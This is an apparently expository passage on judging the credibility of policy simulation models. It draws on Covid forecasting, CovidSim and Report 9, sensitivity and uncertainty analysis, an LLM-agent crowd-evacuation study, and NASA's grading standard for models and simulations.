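Even in these favourable weeks, the models' 95% prediction intervals were too narrow. They contained only about 40% of observations for a typical team and about 79% for the ensemble. On a score that combines 11 prediction intervals with the error of the middle estimate, the ensemble beat a baseline that assumed no change by 46% for cases, 39% for hospital admissions and 58% for deaths.

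How well a model appears to perform depends heavily on the baseline. The model's score was 48% worse for cases and about twice as bad for deaths when compared with a second baseline, made up of forecasts that other teams had issued only four weeks ahead. This comparison is unfair to the model because the short-term forecasters had more recent data for most of the period, and nobody planning six months ahead could have used their forecasts.

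The ensemble was least useful at turning points. It correctly identified whether the numbers were rising, flat or falling 43% of the time, against 33% for random guessing. It detected only 24% of the increases, even though hospitals most need a warning when numbers are rising.

The two kinds of error are hard to separate completely because the boundary between them depends on which assumptions the scenario writers specify. In the summer of 2021, the ensemble missed the timing and size of the Delta wave, although the scenarios had covered a realistic range for how easily Delta spreads. Howerton and colleagues suggest several causes, including vaccine protection that faded unexpectedly fast and changes in people's behaviour. If the scenario writers had specified how fast protection would fade, the same mistake would have counted as a scenario error. Howerton and colleagues propose a cleaner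 test: rerunning the models with the assumptions corrected.

They also expected the most realistic scenario to produce the best projections, but it did so in only 57% of the comparisons. In the rest, the ensemble's projections were sometimes accurate even though the scenario's assumptions were wrong.

Two of the rounds informed the US decision in September 2022 to recommend a new booster vaccine for a wide range of ages. The result that mattered most for policy was the difference between the scenarios with and without a broad booster campaign. Only one of those futures happened, so nobody could compare that difference with data, and Howerton and colleagues did not try to assess it.

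### When nobody has observed the policy's effect

For many policy models, nobody can collect data on how the real system behaves. Sargent, Goldsman and Yaacoub (2016), in *A Tutorial on the Operational Validation of Simulation Models*, warn that a high degree of confidence in such a model is usually impossible. They recommend exploring the model's behaviour thoroughly and comparing it with other valid models. There are several other partial tests, and a reviewer of the insulation model could use all of them.

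One way to compare a model with the real system is to test its parts separately. A ministry may have no data on a national insulation grant, but it can measure how much heat a home loses before and after insulation, and how many homes an installer can treat in a week. The weakness of this approach is that the physical parts are usually the easiest to test. Good data on heat loss can make the whole model look better supported than it is, because the least certain part is how many people will apply for a grant that doesn't exist yet.

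A reviewer can also check whether the model reproduces **known patterns** that the modellers didn't use in calibration. Applications probably rise after a cold winter and slow down once the keenest owners have applied, and a good model should show both. But very different models can produce the same pattern, and some patterns disappear after a tiny change in the assumptions. Istrate (2021), in *Models we Can Trust*, gives a simple example in which everyone prefers option A to option B. The model picks people at random, one at a time, and each person picked chooses A, so everyone ends up there. If each person picked has a 1% chance of choosing B by mistake, about ten people in a population of 1,000 will be at B at any time, and the chance of finding everyone at A is less than 1 in 20,000. Nearly everyone still chooses A, but it is no longer true that everyone does, so it is safer to test a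 model on approximate patterns than on exact ones.

A **natural experiment** is an event that changed the policy for some people but not for other, similar people. Suppose an earlier scheme gave grants only to households earning less than £30,000. Households just below the limit should be much like those just above it, so the difference in how many insulated their homes is a good estimate of the grant's effect. The ministry can run its model for the same households and check whether it reproduces that difference. Of all these substitutes, this is the best evidence for ranking options, because it shows what people did when the policy changed. But the estimate applies to households near the limit, and richer or poorer ones may respond differently. It also comes from a small scheme, and a national one could push up installers' prices. If some people under-reported their income to qualify, the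 two groups were not alike.

Agreement between independently built models is some evidence that a result doesn't depend on one team's choices, but the strength of that evidence depends on what the models share. Suppose ten models each have a typical error of 10%. If the errors are independent, averaging the models cuts the error to about 3%. If a shared faulty assumption contributes a typical error of 8%, and only the remaining 6% is independent, the average is still off by about 8%. (Independent errors combine as squares, so 8% and 6% together make 10%.) The disagreement between the models would reveal only the independent part, so they would look more accurate than they are.

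Several climate models of the 1970s shared the error of ignoring the oceans' uptake of heat. A modeller who compared them with each other in 1975 would have found agreement and no sign of the error. The pandemic teams built their models separately, but they used the same scenarios and calibrated to the same official data. A reviewer should therefore ask for a list of the data, theories and code the models share before counting them as independent evidence.

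Finally, the ministry can use **expert review** of the results. If it has some real data, it can run a version of the Turing test suggested by Sargent, in which experts receive a shuffled set of graphs from the model and the real system and try to tell which are which. If they can, their reasons may show what is wrong with the model. Without real data, the reviewer can ask experts to write down the direction and rough size of the effect they expect *before* they see the model's result, which makes it harder for them to rationalise that result. As in a review of the concept, experts may share the modellers' mistaken beliefs. They may also reject a surprising result that is correct, and surprising results are one of the main reasons to build a model.

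### Simulated crowds at a graduation ceremony

*What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (Li, Das and Shirado, 2025) shows how officials deal with these limits in practice. The researchers spent about 16 months with a university's emergency planners, building simulations in which a large language model decides what each simulated person does. Such a model can write a believable message for someone who would never act that way, which is one reason simulated populations need their own safeguards.

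In the first version, 100 simulated students received an official lockdown message and passed on their own interpretations of it online. The planners cared about misinformation, but they doubted the simulation's practical value because they had no way to check it. They couldn't easily obtain social media data from earlier emergencies, and some of the important conversations would have been private. So the project moved to simulating a stadium evacuation during the annual graduation ceremony, which everyone could watch.

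The researchers joined the planners at the ceremony in May 2025 and found that their model had left out family and friends, who made up more than half of the real crowd. It had simulated only students and some coordinators to direct them. After the ceremony, many students went to find their families, which caused the worst congestion. The researchers rebuilt the model with nearly 13,000 people, including relatives. The planners agreed that it now resembled an ordinary ceremony, partly because the simulated and real crowds both took about 20 minutes to leave.

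The planners were then willing to use the model for emergencies. In a simulated storm, opening an extra exit cut the time needed to evacuate 80% of the crowd by 23%, while moving the coordinators made little difference. The university began a formal review of the exit, and the planners adopted new guidance for coordinators and separate procedures for different kinds of emergency.

Li and colleagues conclude that the planners found simulations useful only when they could check them against something they knew, and that trust gained in routine situations carried over to emergencies. This is a convincing description of how the planners behaved, although it comes from one university. It is less convincing as a guide to how much trust the simulation deserved, because people leaving a ceremony are in no danger and nobody observed how this crowd would respond to a bomb threat. The result about the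 exit is probably more reliable than the rest, because it depends largely on the stadium's layout and where families sit.

The check was also weaker than it looks. The researchers added families to the model after watching the 2025 ceremony, and the planners then compared the new version with that same ceremony and with their memories of earlier ones. The 2025 ceremony had therefore become calibration data. A better test would be to record the model's prediction for the next ceremony, including where congestion will form, and then compare it with what happens. Li and colleagues did not test whether the new procedures make anyone safer, but they suggest first testing whether the training changes what coordinators do in drills.

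## Measuring uncertainty and finding the assumptions that matter

Even without an observed outcome to compare with its model, a ministry can find out how much the model's result depends on unknowns. Uncertainty analysis measures how much the result could plausibly vary, and sensitivity analysis identifies which inputs would cause that variation.

### Four sources of uncertainty

Suppose the energy ministry's model predicts that insulation grants will save households £10.5 million a year. The model uses random numbers to decide which households apply, so two runs with identical inputs give different totals. This *random variation* is the easiest source of uncertainty to deal with, because averaging over more runs reduces it. *An Easy-to-Use Tool to Predict SARS-CoV-2 Risk of Infection in Closed Settings*, which simulates infections among workers, found that the variation fell roughly in inverse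 proportion to the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes about four times as many runs.

*Parameter uncertainty* comes from numbers whose true value the ministry doesn't know exactly, such as the average energy saved per home. *Structural uncertainty* is about which equations to use, such as whether the model should treat each household's application as independent. *Future inputs*, such as the price of gas in five years, come from outside the model and have no true value yet.

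Extra computing reduces only the first of these, while better measurement can reduce the second. The other two usually require running the model with different equations or different assumptions about the future.

### Carrying parameter uncertainty through a model

Monte Carlo sampling measures how uncertainty in a model's parameters affects its results. The analyst gives each uncertain parameter a probability distribution, draws a random value from each distribution and runs the model. After thousands of runs, each with new draws, the spread of the results shows how much this uncertainty could change the answer.

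The ministry calculated its £10.5 million by assuming that 50,000 homes each save 3,000 kWh a year, at 7p per kWh. Suppose the standard deviation is 20% for the number of homes and 30% for the saving per home. If the two are independent and follow lognormal distributions (bell curves on a logarithmic scale), 95% of the results lie between about £4.9 million and £19.7 million.

This interval is narrower than the full range of what might happen, because it was calculated with a fixed gas price and a single equation. If gas cost 14p, both ends would double. If people used a third of the saving to keep their homes warmer, which the equation ignores, both ends would fall by a third. With a million samples instead of a thousand, the ends would be more precise, but the interval would be no narrower. The 20% and 30% are also judgements, which someone has to defend.

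### Ranking the inputs

Analysts often test sensitivity by changing one input at a time and leaving the rest at their best estimates. *Variance-based sensitivity analysis* changes them all together and works out how much of the variance in the result, Y, comes from each input. It gives each input X_i two scores:

S_i = Var[E(Y | X_i)] / Var(Y)

T_i = E[Var(Y | X_~i)] / Var(Y)

E(Y | X_i) is the average result for a given value of X_i while the other inputs vary, and X_~i means every input except X_i. The *first-order index*, S_i, is the share of the variance that the ministry could expect to remove by learning the true value of X_i. The *total-effect index*, T_i, is the share that would remain, on average, if it learned the true values of all the other inputs. The difference between the two indices is due to interactions, where the effect of one input depends on the value of another.

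Take a model with two independent inputs, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 (standard normal distributions):

Y = X1 + X2 + 2·X1·X2

The three terms are uncorrelated, so the variance of Y is the sum of their variances, 1 + 1 + 4 = 6. For a given X1, the average of Y is X1, which has a variance of 1, so S1 = 1/6. By symmetry, S2 is also 1/6. The interaction accounts for the remaining two thirds. If X2 is known, the variance left in Y is (1 + 2·X2)², which averages 5, so T1 = 5/6.

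An analyst who changes one input at a time from zero will miss the interaction, because 2·X1·X2 is zero whenever either input is. The apparent effect of X1 depends entirely on where the analyst happens to hold X2:

| X2 held at | Model becomes | Effect of raising X1 by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | Y = −0.5 | 0 |
| 0 | Y = X1 | 1 |
| 1 | Y = 1 + 3·X1 | 3 |

The problem gets worse as inputs are added. Andrea Saltelli and Paola Annoni pointed out in 2010 that if the possible input values form a cube, changing one input at a time only reaches points inside the largest ball that fits in it. The ball covers 79% of the space with two inputs, when it is a circle in a square, but 0.25% with ten. Changing one input at a time is still common, and the 2024 workplace infection model relied on it.

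Estimating both indices by the standard sampling method takes N × (k + 2) runs for k inputs, where N is often in the thousands, which may be too many for a slow model. Fixing a whole group of inputs and measuring how much the spread of the results shrinks takes fewer runs. *Simulation of the COVID-19 pandemic on the social network of Slovenia* (2020) did this for an uncontrolled epidemic. Fixing the assumptions about how the virus spreads reduced the uncertainty most, while fixing the starting conditions and the social network reduced it only in the early stage.

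Sensitivity indices depend on the ranges that the analyst chose, so an input with an unjustifiably narrow range will look unimportant. The indices can also rank inputs correctly for an output that isn't the one relevant to the decision. For example, the severity of next winter may explain most of the variance in heating bills but affect bills under a 30% grant and a 50% grant almost equally. If the ministry is choosing between the two grants, it should calculate the indices for the difference in bills between them.

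### CovidSim in March 2020

CovidSim is an individual-based model, which means it simulates each person separately. Neil Ferguson's group at Imperial College London adapted it from a model of pandemic influenza. CovidSim divides a map of Britain into squares one kilometre across and assigns every simulated person to a household and, where appropriate, a school, university or workplace. It can therefore represent school closures directly, whereas simpler models just lower the average rate of contact between people.

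The group used it for Report 9, released on 16 March 2020. The report compared *mitigation*, which slows an epidemic without stopping its growth, with *suppression*, which makes cases fall. Until then, the government's scientific advisers on SAGE (the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies) had favoured a form of mitigation. They feared that suppressing the virus in spring would only lead to a disastrous second wave in autumn. Report 9 projected that demand for critical care under mitigation would be at least eight times the number of beds. SAGE advised closing schools on 18 March, and a national lockdown began on 23 March.

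Birch (2021), in *Science and policy in extremis*, warns against giving one model too much credit for the change. SAGE had expected since late February that hospitals might run out of beds, and many models supported this, as did the news from Wuhan and Lombardy. In his view, Report 9's main contribution was to introduce the option of closing schools repeatedly, for about two thirds of the time, until there was a vaccine.

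The best-known figure, about half a million deaths if nobody did anything, hardly needed a simulation. In *Witness Statement of Professor Neil Ferguson*, Ferguson (2023) told the UK's Covid-19 Inquiry that any of the advisers' epidemic models would have projected at least 80% of the population becoming infected. If 80% of about 67 million people were infected and 0.9 to 1% of them died, there would be roughly 480,000 to 540,000 deaths. At a death rate of 0.4%, near the bottom of his group's range, there would be about 210,000. The death rate was therefore the input that mattered most, and it came from early clinical data, not from the simulation's 1 km squares.

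### The dispute over the code

Imperial did not publish the code with the report. Ferguson had said that it was "all in my head, completely undocumented". *Enhancing Covid-19 Decision-Making by Creating an Assurance Case for Simulation Models* (2020) quoted this remark and called for a documented argument that an influenza model, with its original parameters, was suitable for a new disease. Engineers from Microsoft and GitHub helped the group reorganise the program, and the group released the new version in April. Software engineers were scathing about it. One critic called the code "horrible", though *Critiqued Coronavirus Simulation Gets Thumbs up from Code-Checking Efforts* (Chawla, 2020) reports that he added that such faults are to be expected from scientists who aren't software specialists.

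Stephen Eglen, a Cambridge researcher, then tested whether he could reproduce the results. He had co-founded CODECHECK, a service that reruns the programs behind scientific papers. Eglen ran the released code and summarised the output with Ferguson's scripts. The University of Cambridge reported that his files were identical to those from Ferguson's own runs, and that most of the numbers were within 5% of those in Report 9. CODECHECK (2020) published his certificate on 29 May. In June, physicists at the University of Edinburgh posted a second study, *Reproducing the long term predictions from Imperial College CovidSim Report 9*.

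With his check, Eglen answered the charge that the published numbers were an accident of messy code. He did not check the epidemiology, and rerunning a program repeats any mistake in its equations. He also tested the reorganised version of the code. A later team reproduced Report 9 exactly with the original code, but only on Microsoft's cloud computers and not on an ordinary Linux machine.

Better evidence against a serious coding error comes from models that shared none of the code. Ferguson says his group used a simpler model in its next global report and got almost identical results for the UK, and that a separate model at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine gave very similar ones. The code's untidiness therefore probably didn't change the conclusion. The critics were still right that the code was a poor basis for national policy, because nobody outside the group could inspect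 it when the decision was made.

### Nineteen parameters out of 940

In 2021, researchers working for the Royal Society's pandemic modelling initiative published the uncertainty analysis that Report 9 had lacked. CovidSim has 940 input parameters, many of which, such as those for vaccines, have no effect in a Covid simulation. With advice from the Imperial group, the researchers picked 60 to vary in preliminary tests and kept the 19 most influential. They gave each a range based on data or expert opinion, treated every value within it as equally likely, and ran the model 3,000 times for each of two suppression scenarios. They needed fewer runs because they used an adaptive method that sampled the influential inputs more finely than the rest.

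In both scenarios, schools close and social distancing begins when weekly intensive-care admissions pass one threshold, and both measures end when admissions fall below another. R0 is the number of people each infected person would infect if nobody were immune and no measures were taken.

| | Stricter scenario | Looser scenario |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Weekly admissions that start / stop the measures | 60 / 15 | 400 / 300 |
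| Variance explained by the three main inputs | about 50% | about 67% |
| Variance explained by all 19 inputs singly | just under 80% | about 90% |
| Amplification of input uncertainty | 3 times | 2 times |

The three main inputs were the latent period (the time between catching the virus and becoming infectious), the effectiveness of social distancing, and the delay before people with symptoms isolate. The latent period mattered only briefly, at the start. The other two describe how people respond to the policy. *Uncertainty quantification and sensitivity analysis of COVID-19 exit strategies* reached a similar result with a different model, in which most of the uncertainty came from how well each strategy would be carried out rather than from the biology of the virus. Ferguson says that very few models are built to predict changes in behaviour, because nobody understands those changes well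 enough.

The researchers calculated the amplification by dividing the standard deviation of the output by its mean, doing the same for the inputs, and dividing the first result by the second. If the inputs are typically uncertain by 15%, an amplification of three makes the predicted deaths uncertain by about 45%.

Exponential growth makes it hard for a model to avoid amplifying uncertainty in its inputs. In early March, SAGE assumed that infections doubled every four to six days. At five days, they would multiply about 18-fold in three weeks. Retrospective estimates cited by Birch put total infections in England at 20,000 to 28,000 on 2 March and 1.9 to 2.3 million on 23 March. That is nearly a 90-fold increase, or a doubling about every 3.3 days.

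Report 9 predicted 8,700 deaths for the stricter scenario. The new runs averaged almost twice that, and a few outcomes were five or six times as high. In the looser scenario, a policymaker shown only the single prediction would have expected 50,000 deaths after about 600 days, but the same model could also reach that number in under 200 days.

Actual deaths were higher than even these wide distributions predicted, especially under the stricter scenario. The simulated epidemics grew too slowly at first, and the researchers inferred that the real one had started earlier than Report 9 assumed. They had varied the parameters but held the scenario and the equations fixed, so their intervals left out two of the four sources of uncertainty.

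Whether this discredits the advice of 16 March depends on what people used the model for. It was a poor forecast of deaths under suppression but a much stronger reason to reject mitigation, because the beds would have been enough only if the model had overestimated demand for critical care eightfold. The 2021 study didn't test the mitigation results, but a two- or threefold error would not have reversed them. On deaths alone, six times the 8,700 is about 52,000, still only a tenth of the toll with no action. Some philosophers, including Eric Winsberg, have argued that the assumptions were too tentative to justify such drastic measures. That objection is strongest when applied to the social and economic effects of suppression, which Report 9 called "profound" but did not estimate.

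The earlier plan needed far more precision because it relied on adjusting restrictions to produce a manageable wave over the summer. No one can steer an epidemic to a chosen peak when infections may double in three days or in six. The BBC reported that Sir Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser at the time, later told the Inquiry that scientists had been "wrong" to think they could control the wave this way.

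### Comparing models with different structures

Sampling the parameters of one model can't show what a different set of equations would predict. The most direct way to find out is to give several teams the same question. SPI-M-O, SAGE's modelling subgroup, used this as its main method of validation. Ferguson says it nearly always asked three or more groups about a policy, and typically combined 8 to 12 models for its short-term projections.

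A comparison from March 2020 shows how much a model's structure can matter. Ferguson's colleague Steven Riley wrote a paper assuming that frightened people would cut their contacts without being told to, and that the death rate would rise four- or fivefold once hospitals were overwhelmed. In his model, the epidemic lasted up to 18 months and killed between 400,000 and 1.7 million people. Sampling within CovidSim would not have produced that result at the time, however extensive the sampling. Ferguson thought the extra assumptions were too hard to defend. He says that both effects later appeared in several countries, but that death rates rose less than Riley had assumed and the epidemics did not last dramatically longer.

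The spread of such results is not a probability distribution. If eight models out of ten predict a shortage of beds, it doesn't follow that the chance of a shortage is 80%, because nobody drew the ten models at random from all the models that might be true. They exist because particular teams had funding and code available. If one team submits three versions of its model, its opinion counts three times. And if the teams share a mistaken assumption, as SAGE's did about the doubling time, the truth can lie outside the range of their results.

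Users can treat a spread of model results as something closer to a probability when the models have a track record. If a group's past 95% intervals contained only 79% of outcomes, as the US scenario hub's did even in favourable weeks, users can widen its new ones. This works for short-term forecasts, which modellers can score every week. For a one-off policy, it is better to show the models' results side by side and name the assumption that makes them differ.

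### False certainty

The economist Charles Manski uses the term "incredible certitude" for exact predictions based on weak evidence. His standard example is the US Congressional Budget Office, which must estimate how proposed laws would affect the budget. In March 2010, it predicted that the main health reform bill would cut the deficit by $138 billion over ten years. It gave no range, although the effect depended on how employers, insurers and patients would respond to the law, which nobody could predict precisely.

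Manski also describes "duelling certitudes", or firm conclusions that contradict each other. In the 1990s, RAND concluded that treating heavy cocaine users was a much cheaper way to reduce consumption than intercepting smugglers, while a study by the Institute for Defense Analyses favoured interception. A committee that Manski chaired found that neither study was a sound basis for policy. Each study's conclusion depended on assumptions that supporters of the other had no reason to accept.

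Manski recommends starting with what the data show under the weakest assumptions, then adding stronger ones openly. Suppose the ministry surveys households that were offered a grant. Only 60% reply, and half of those have insulated their homes. Without any assumption about the households that didn't reply, the true share could be anywhere from 30% (if none of them insulated) to 70% (if all of them did). If the ministry assumes that these households resemble the ones that replied, the estimate is exactly 50%. The extra precision comes entirely from that assumption, and Manski would have the ministry publish both answers.

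The Covid Inquiry has faced a similar complaint. Its 2025 report estimated that locking down a week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England's first wave, according to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry*. *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* (Johnston, 2026), a GB News article, reports that Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson accused the inquiry of presenting speculative modelling as historical fact. They are right that the figure isn't an observed fact, since the earlier lockdown never happened, but that doesn't mean the true number is small. With infections doubling every few days, almost any model will show a large benefit from acting a week sooner, although the exact figure is the least reliable part of the estimate.

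### Auditing the assumptions

An analyst can do the mathematics of sensitivity analysis perfectly and still mislead, by varying only the inputs that don't matter or by modelling the wrong question. In 2013, Saltelli and colleagues proposed *sensitivity auditing*, which extends the check to how people built the model and what they use it for. Its seven rules, paraphrased, tell an auditor to:

1. Check whether someone is using the model to lend authority to a decision already made.
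2. Hunt for assumptions that the modellers never wrote down.
3. Look for uncertainty that someone has exaggerated or played down to suit a purpose.
4. Find the sensitive assumptions before publication, because opponents will find them afterwards.
5. Make the model open enough for outsiders to examine.
6. Ask whether the modellers did the right sums as well as whether they did the sums right.
7. Vary all the uncertain inputs together, not one at a time.

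Report 9 would have done badly on the fourth, fifth and seventh. The sixth is Balci's type III error under another name. The first and third require a judgement about motives, which makes them easy to abuse. A lobbyist could use them to cast doubt on any model, since every model contains undocumented assumptions. An audit is fairer if the auditor has to show that a reasonable alternative assumption changes the result enough to affect the decision.

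### When a wide range gets in the way

Officials often resist ranges. Manski repeats a story in which President Lyndon Johnson tells an economist that ranges are for cattle and demands a number. Some scientists have defended definite predictions too. *Dynamic causal modelling of COVID-19* (2020) described the coming months in a "deliberately definitive fashion", on the grounds that uncertainty itself causes anxiety and damages confidence in the economy. But when a confident forecast fails, people who planned around it are worse off. This one depended on lasting immunity, among other assumptions, and by late 2020 modellers were having to add waning immunity to their models.

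Deliberate delay is a more serious worry. Naomi Oreskes, who argued in 1994 that nobody can validate a model of the earth, later documented with Erik Conway how tobacco companies and opponents of environmental rules used scientific uncertainty to put off regulation. Such groups can quote a wide range in their favour. Unintended delay can also do great damage. *On the uncertainty of real-time predictions of epidemic growths* (Alberti and Faranda, 2020) found that the uncertainty in simple forecasts of Covid infections was large early on and shrank significantly only after the peak. A government that waited for a narrow range would have received it too late for the decision to matter. Even at SAGE's assumed rate of one doubling every five days, a two-week wait means seven times as many infections.

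Analysts can report the full range and also show whether the same option does better across it. In the summer of 2020, Cornell University had to decide whether to bring students back to campus, when nobody had accurately measured how the virus spread among students. Its modellers ran 2,000 combinations of plausible parameter values for teaching on campus, and extended the analysis to the extra uncertainties of teaching online, according to *Modeling for COVID-19 college reopening decisions*. If one option does better in nearly all such combinations, officials need not wait for a narrower range. If the better option keeps changing, sensitivity indices for the difference between the options show what to measure next, and officials can weigh the value of that measurement against the harm from delay.

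## Grading credibility and signing the model off

Checking a model's assumptions, data and code and comparing the model with the real system can produce hundreds of pages of evidence. The official making the decision needs a short account of how far to trust the results, and someone has to take responsibility for using them. NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) sets out one of the most detailed procedures for producing that account.

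The standard grew out of the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. Foam had struck Columbia's left wing at launch, and while the shuttle was in orbit, engineers used a model called Crater to estimate the damage to its heat-resistant tiles. The piece of foam was hundreds of times larger than those the model had been tested on. Crater predicted deep damage, but the engineers believed the model overestimated damage and discounted the result. Columbia broke up on re-entry, killing all seven astronauts.

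In January 2004, a NASA team that studied the lessons of the accident called for an agency-wide standard on models. According to *NASA Standard for Models and Simulations*, by Babula, Bertch and colleagues, the team didn't ask for a grading scale. NASA's chief engineer added that request in 2006, for decisions that affect human safety or mission success. NASA issued the first permanent version of the standard in 2008 and the current one in March 2024. A handbook, NASA (2026), explains how to apply the standard. NASA approved the final handbook on 3 February 2026, although many of its pages still have "DRAFT" at the top.

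### How much rigour a decision needs

A team begins by recording the model's intended use, including the decision that the results will inform. It then rates the decision's *consequence*, meaning how much harm a wrong choice could do, from I to V. It also rates the model's *influence* on the decision, from 1 to 5. Influence is lowest when there is ample evidence from the real system, and highest when the model is the only information available. NASA combines the two ratings in a matrix:

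| Influence | I: Negligible | II: Minor | III: Moderate | IV: Significant | V: Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5: Controlling | Optional | Discretion | Full | Full | Full |
| 4: Significant | Optional | Discretion | Discretion | Full | Full |
| 3: Moderate | Optional | Discretion | Discretion | Discretion | Full |
| 2: Minor | Optional | Optional | Optional | Discretion | Discretion |
| 1: Negligible | Optional | Optional | Optional | Optional | Discretion |

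"Full" means the team should follow the whole standard. "Discretion" means project managers decide how much of it to follow jointly with a technical authority (an official to whom NASA has delegated approval of technical matters). The standard is binding only when a NASA directive cites it, but NASA strongly recommends it for critical decisions.

Suppose the energy ministry's insulation grants would cost £50 million, or 12.5% of its £400 million budget. On NASA's example cost scale, more than 10% of the budget is level IV and more than 15% is level V, so wasting the whole sum would be level IV. Nobody has run a national grant before, and the ministry has good records from a smaller scheme but no second model, so the model's influence on the decision is rated 4. The model therefore has to meet the full standard.

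Models of new policies will often rate 4 or 5 for influence, because the observations that would lower the rating don't exist yet. As a result, the models that are hardest to test often need the most rigour. NASA lets projects adapt the matrix, and a ministry would need to do so, because NASA's consequences include injuries, damaged hardware and missed launch windows but not, for example, higher rents.

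### Grading the insulation model

The team also records its acceptance criteria, including the lowest grade it will accept for each of 11 factors. Five concern how the team built the model, and the other six concern a particular use of it. Since 2024, NASA has had teams assess the two groups of factors separately, because some teams only build models and others only use them.

Grades run from 0, for insufficient evidence, to 4. For validation, they work like this:

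1. Experts have confirmed that the concept is sound and addresses the problem.
2. Some important outputs match measurements from a similar system.
3. All important outputs match measurements of the real system in a representative environment.
4. All outputs match measurements of the real system in its actual environment, across its whole range of operation.

At grades 2 to 4, matching a more detailed model that has earned the same grade also counts. A team must meet every condition to earn a grade.

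The table grades the insulation model. The evidence and thresholds are invented.

| Factor | Evidence | Threshold | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Building the model** | | | |
| Data pedigree | Most data come from published surveys, with estimated errors | 2 | 2 |
| Verification | Rigorous tests covered every component and connection, and all important errors were within limits | 3 | 3 |
| Validation | Experts approved the concept, but nobody has compared the model with the earlier scheme | 2 | 1 |
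| Technical review | Ministry analysts held a formal review | 3 | 2 |
| Management | The team followed approved written procedures | 2 | 2 |
| **Using the model** | | | |
| Similarity to past uses | This is the first use | 1 | 1 |
| Input pedigree | Most inputs come from published forecasts and housing data, with estimated errors | 2 | 2 |
| Uncertainty | The team carried all known sources of uncertainty through to most of the results | 3 | 3 |
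| Robustness | The team measured sensitivity to a third of the inputs, including many of the most important, and to some combinations | 3 | 3 |
| Technical review | A colleague read the results informally | 2 | 1 |
| Management | The team followed approved written procedures | 2 | 2 |

The model's grades are below the thresholds in three areas. The ministry could close the validation gap by running the model for the households in the earlier scheme, provided that the predicted applications agree with the actual ones. To close the other two, it needs a favourable independent review of the model and a formal internal review of the results.

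The team can't raise two of the grades much further. A model that nobody has used before can't get more than 1 for similarity to past uses. Its validation grade can't realistically exceed 2 until the national scheme starts, because grades 3 and 4 require measurements of the real system. A ministry that demanded 3 for validation would rule out almost every model of a new policy. That may be right if a mistake would be catastrophic, but the ministry should know it is making that choice.

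The records of the earlier scheme need checking too. NASA warns that engineers often install instruments to keep a system running safely, and that the readings may be unsuitable for testing a model. Similarly, officials probably collected the scheme's records to pay installers, so they may be reliable on the number of grants but useless on the energy saved.

### What the minister receives

NASA requires a team to report much more than its best estimate. The decision-maker must also receive:

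- the uncertainty in the result, or a clear statement that nobody has estimated it;
- the grades and the gaps;
- warnings about unmet criteria, broken assumptions and known defects;
- the findings of any technical reviews;
- the qualifications of the people who built and used the model;
- the risks of relying on the result, and the reasons for accepting them.

If the model was used outside the conditions it was tested for, the team must attach a warning that explains how far it departed from those conditions and the likely effect on the results. The Crater analysis would have needed such a warning. NASA also recommends reporting dissenting technical opinions.

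For the insulation grants, the summary might read: "We estimate savings of £10.5 million a year, with a 95% range of £4.9 million to £19.7 million if gas prices don't change. We have not tested the predicted number of applications against the earlier scheme. One reviewer thinks that number is too high because there are too few installers." A minister could read that in under a minute and would know what to ask next.

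NASA sets no minimum grades, and its handbook says that complying with the standard doesn't imply any particular grade. A claim that a model complies with NASA's standard is therefore weak evidence of quality unless the grades are reported too.

### Why one overall score misleads

The 2008 version of the standard had eight factors and an overall score. In early drafts, this score was a weighted average of the factor grades. During the final review, NASA's Engineering Management Board replaced the average with the lowest of the eight grades, on the principle that the weakest factor limits overall credibility.

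| Grades on eight factors | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Seven 4s and a 0 for validation | 3.5 | 0 |
| Eight 3s | 3 | 3 |
| Eight 0s | 0 | 0 |

The first model in the table is very well documented, but there is no evidence that it resembles the real system. An equally weighted average of the grades ranks it above the second model, which is good in every respect. Using the lowest grade instead corrects this but ranks the first model no higher than the third, although the first needs only one kind of evidence and the third needs every kind.

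The 2008 version still used averages within some factors. Reviewers' opinions could make up to 30% of a factor's score, so a factor with no evidence could score 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 if its review earned the top grade. Babula and colleagues mention this as the most extreme case. In the 2024 version, technical review is a separate factor and can't raise the grade of any other.

NASA now advises against combining the grades, or comparing one factor's grade with another's, because the factors are largely independent. The grades are also only ranks. The step from 0 to 1 need not equal the step from 3 to 4, so adding them up has no clear meaning. An average can also hide a low grade. With 11 factors, for example, ten 4s and a 0 average 3.6.

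NASA suggests showing all the grades on a chart beside their thresholds. An official who needs a yes or no can require every factor to reach its threshold and a named person to give written reasons for accepting any shortfall.

### Does a high grade mean an accurate model?

One criticism of such scales is that they reward good procedure, even though a team can follow it and still get the wrong answer. Babula and colleagues largely accept this. Their scale assesses results, and the rigour of the work behind them, against factors that affect people's judgement of credibility, and they write that it "does not purport to measure credibility" itself. They assume that more rigorous work generally makes results more credible, all else being equal. The decision-maker sees the estimated uncertainty separately and makes the final judgement.

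This is a reasonable defence of the scale as a summary of evidence. The criticism is also slightly unfair, since a team can't score above 1 for validation without comparing its results with data or with a validated model. But the comparison can be weak. NASA's minimum requirement for a favourable match is that the model's uncertainty range overlaps the range for the data. Suppose the earlier insulation scheme received between 4,900 and 5,100 applications. A model that predicts 2,000 to 6,000 would pass with a central estimate about 20% too low, while one that predicts 5,150 to 5,250 would fail with a central estimate only about 4% too high. Projects can set stricter criteria, such as a fixed tolerance for error.

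A grade can also depend on where the checkers work. Babula and colleagues applied the 2008 scale to a model of vibrations in the James Webb Space Telescope. A team at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center did its own modelling to check the main contractor's results, which is about as thorough as a review can be. But Goddard also managed the telescope project, so the review counted as internal and earned a 2. The same work by a different NASA centre would have earned a 4. Independence is worth valuing, but the difference in grade doesn't reflect the quality of the check.

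*Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (Barbedienne, Lanugue and colleagues, 2026) makes the more damaging criticism that NASA's framework and several similar ones rely on self-reported information, which users have few ways to verify. This matters most when an outside supplier provides the model. NASA's top grade for technical review requires independent reviewers to reproduce the results, but NASA doesn't require a technical review.

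Testing whether the grades predict accuracy would require grading many models before their results were known, then comparing the grades with the models' later errors. Until then, a low grade is more informative than a high one because it identifies missing evidence.

### Medical devices

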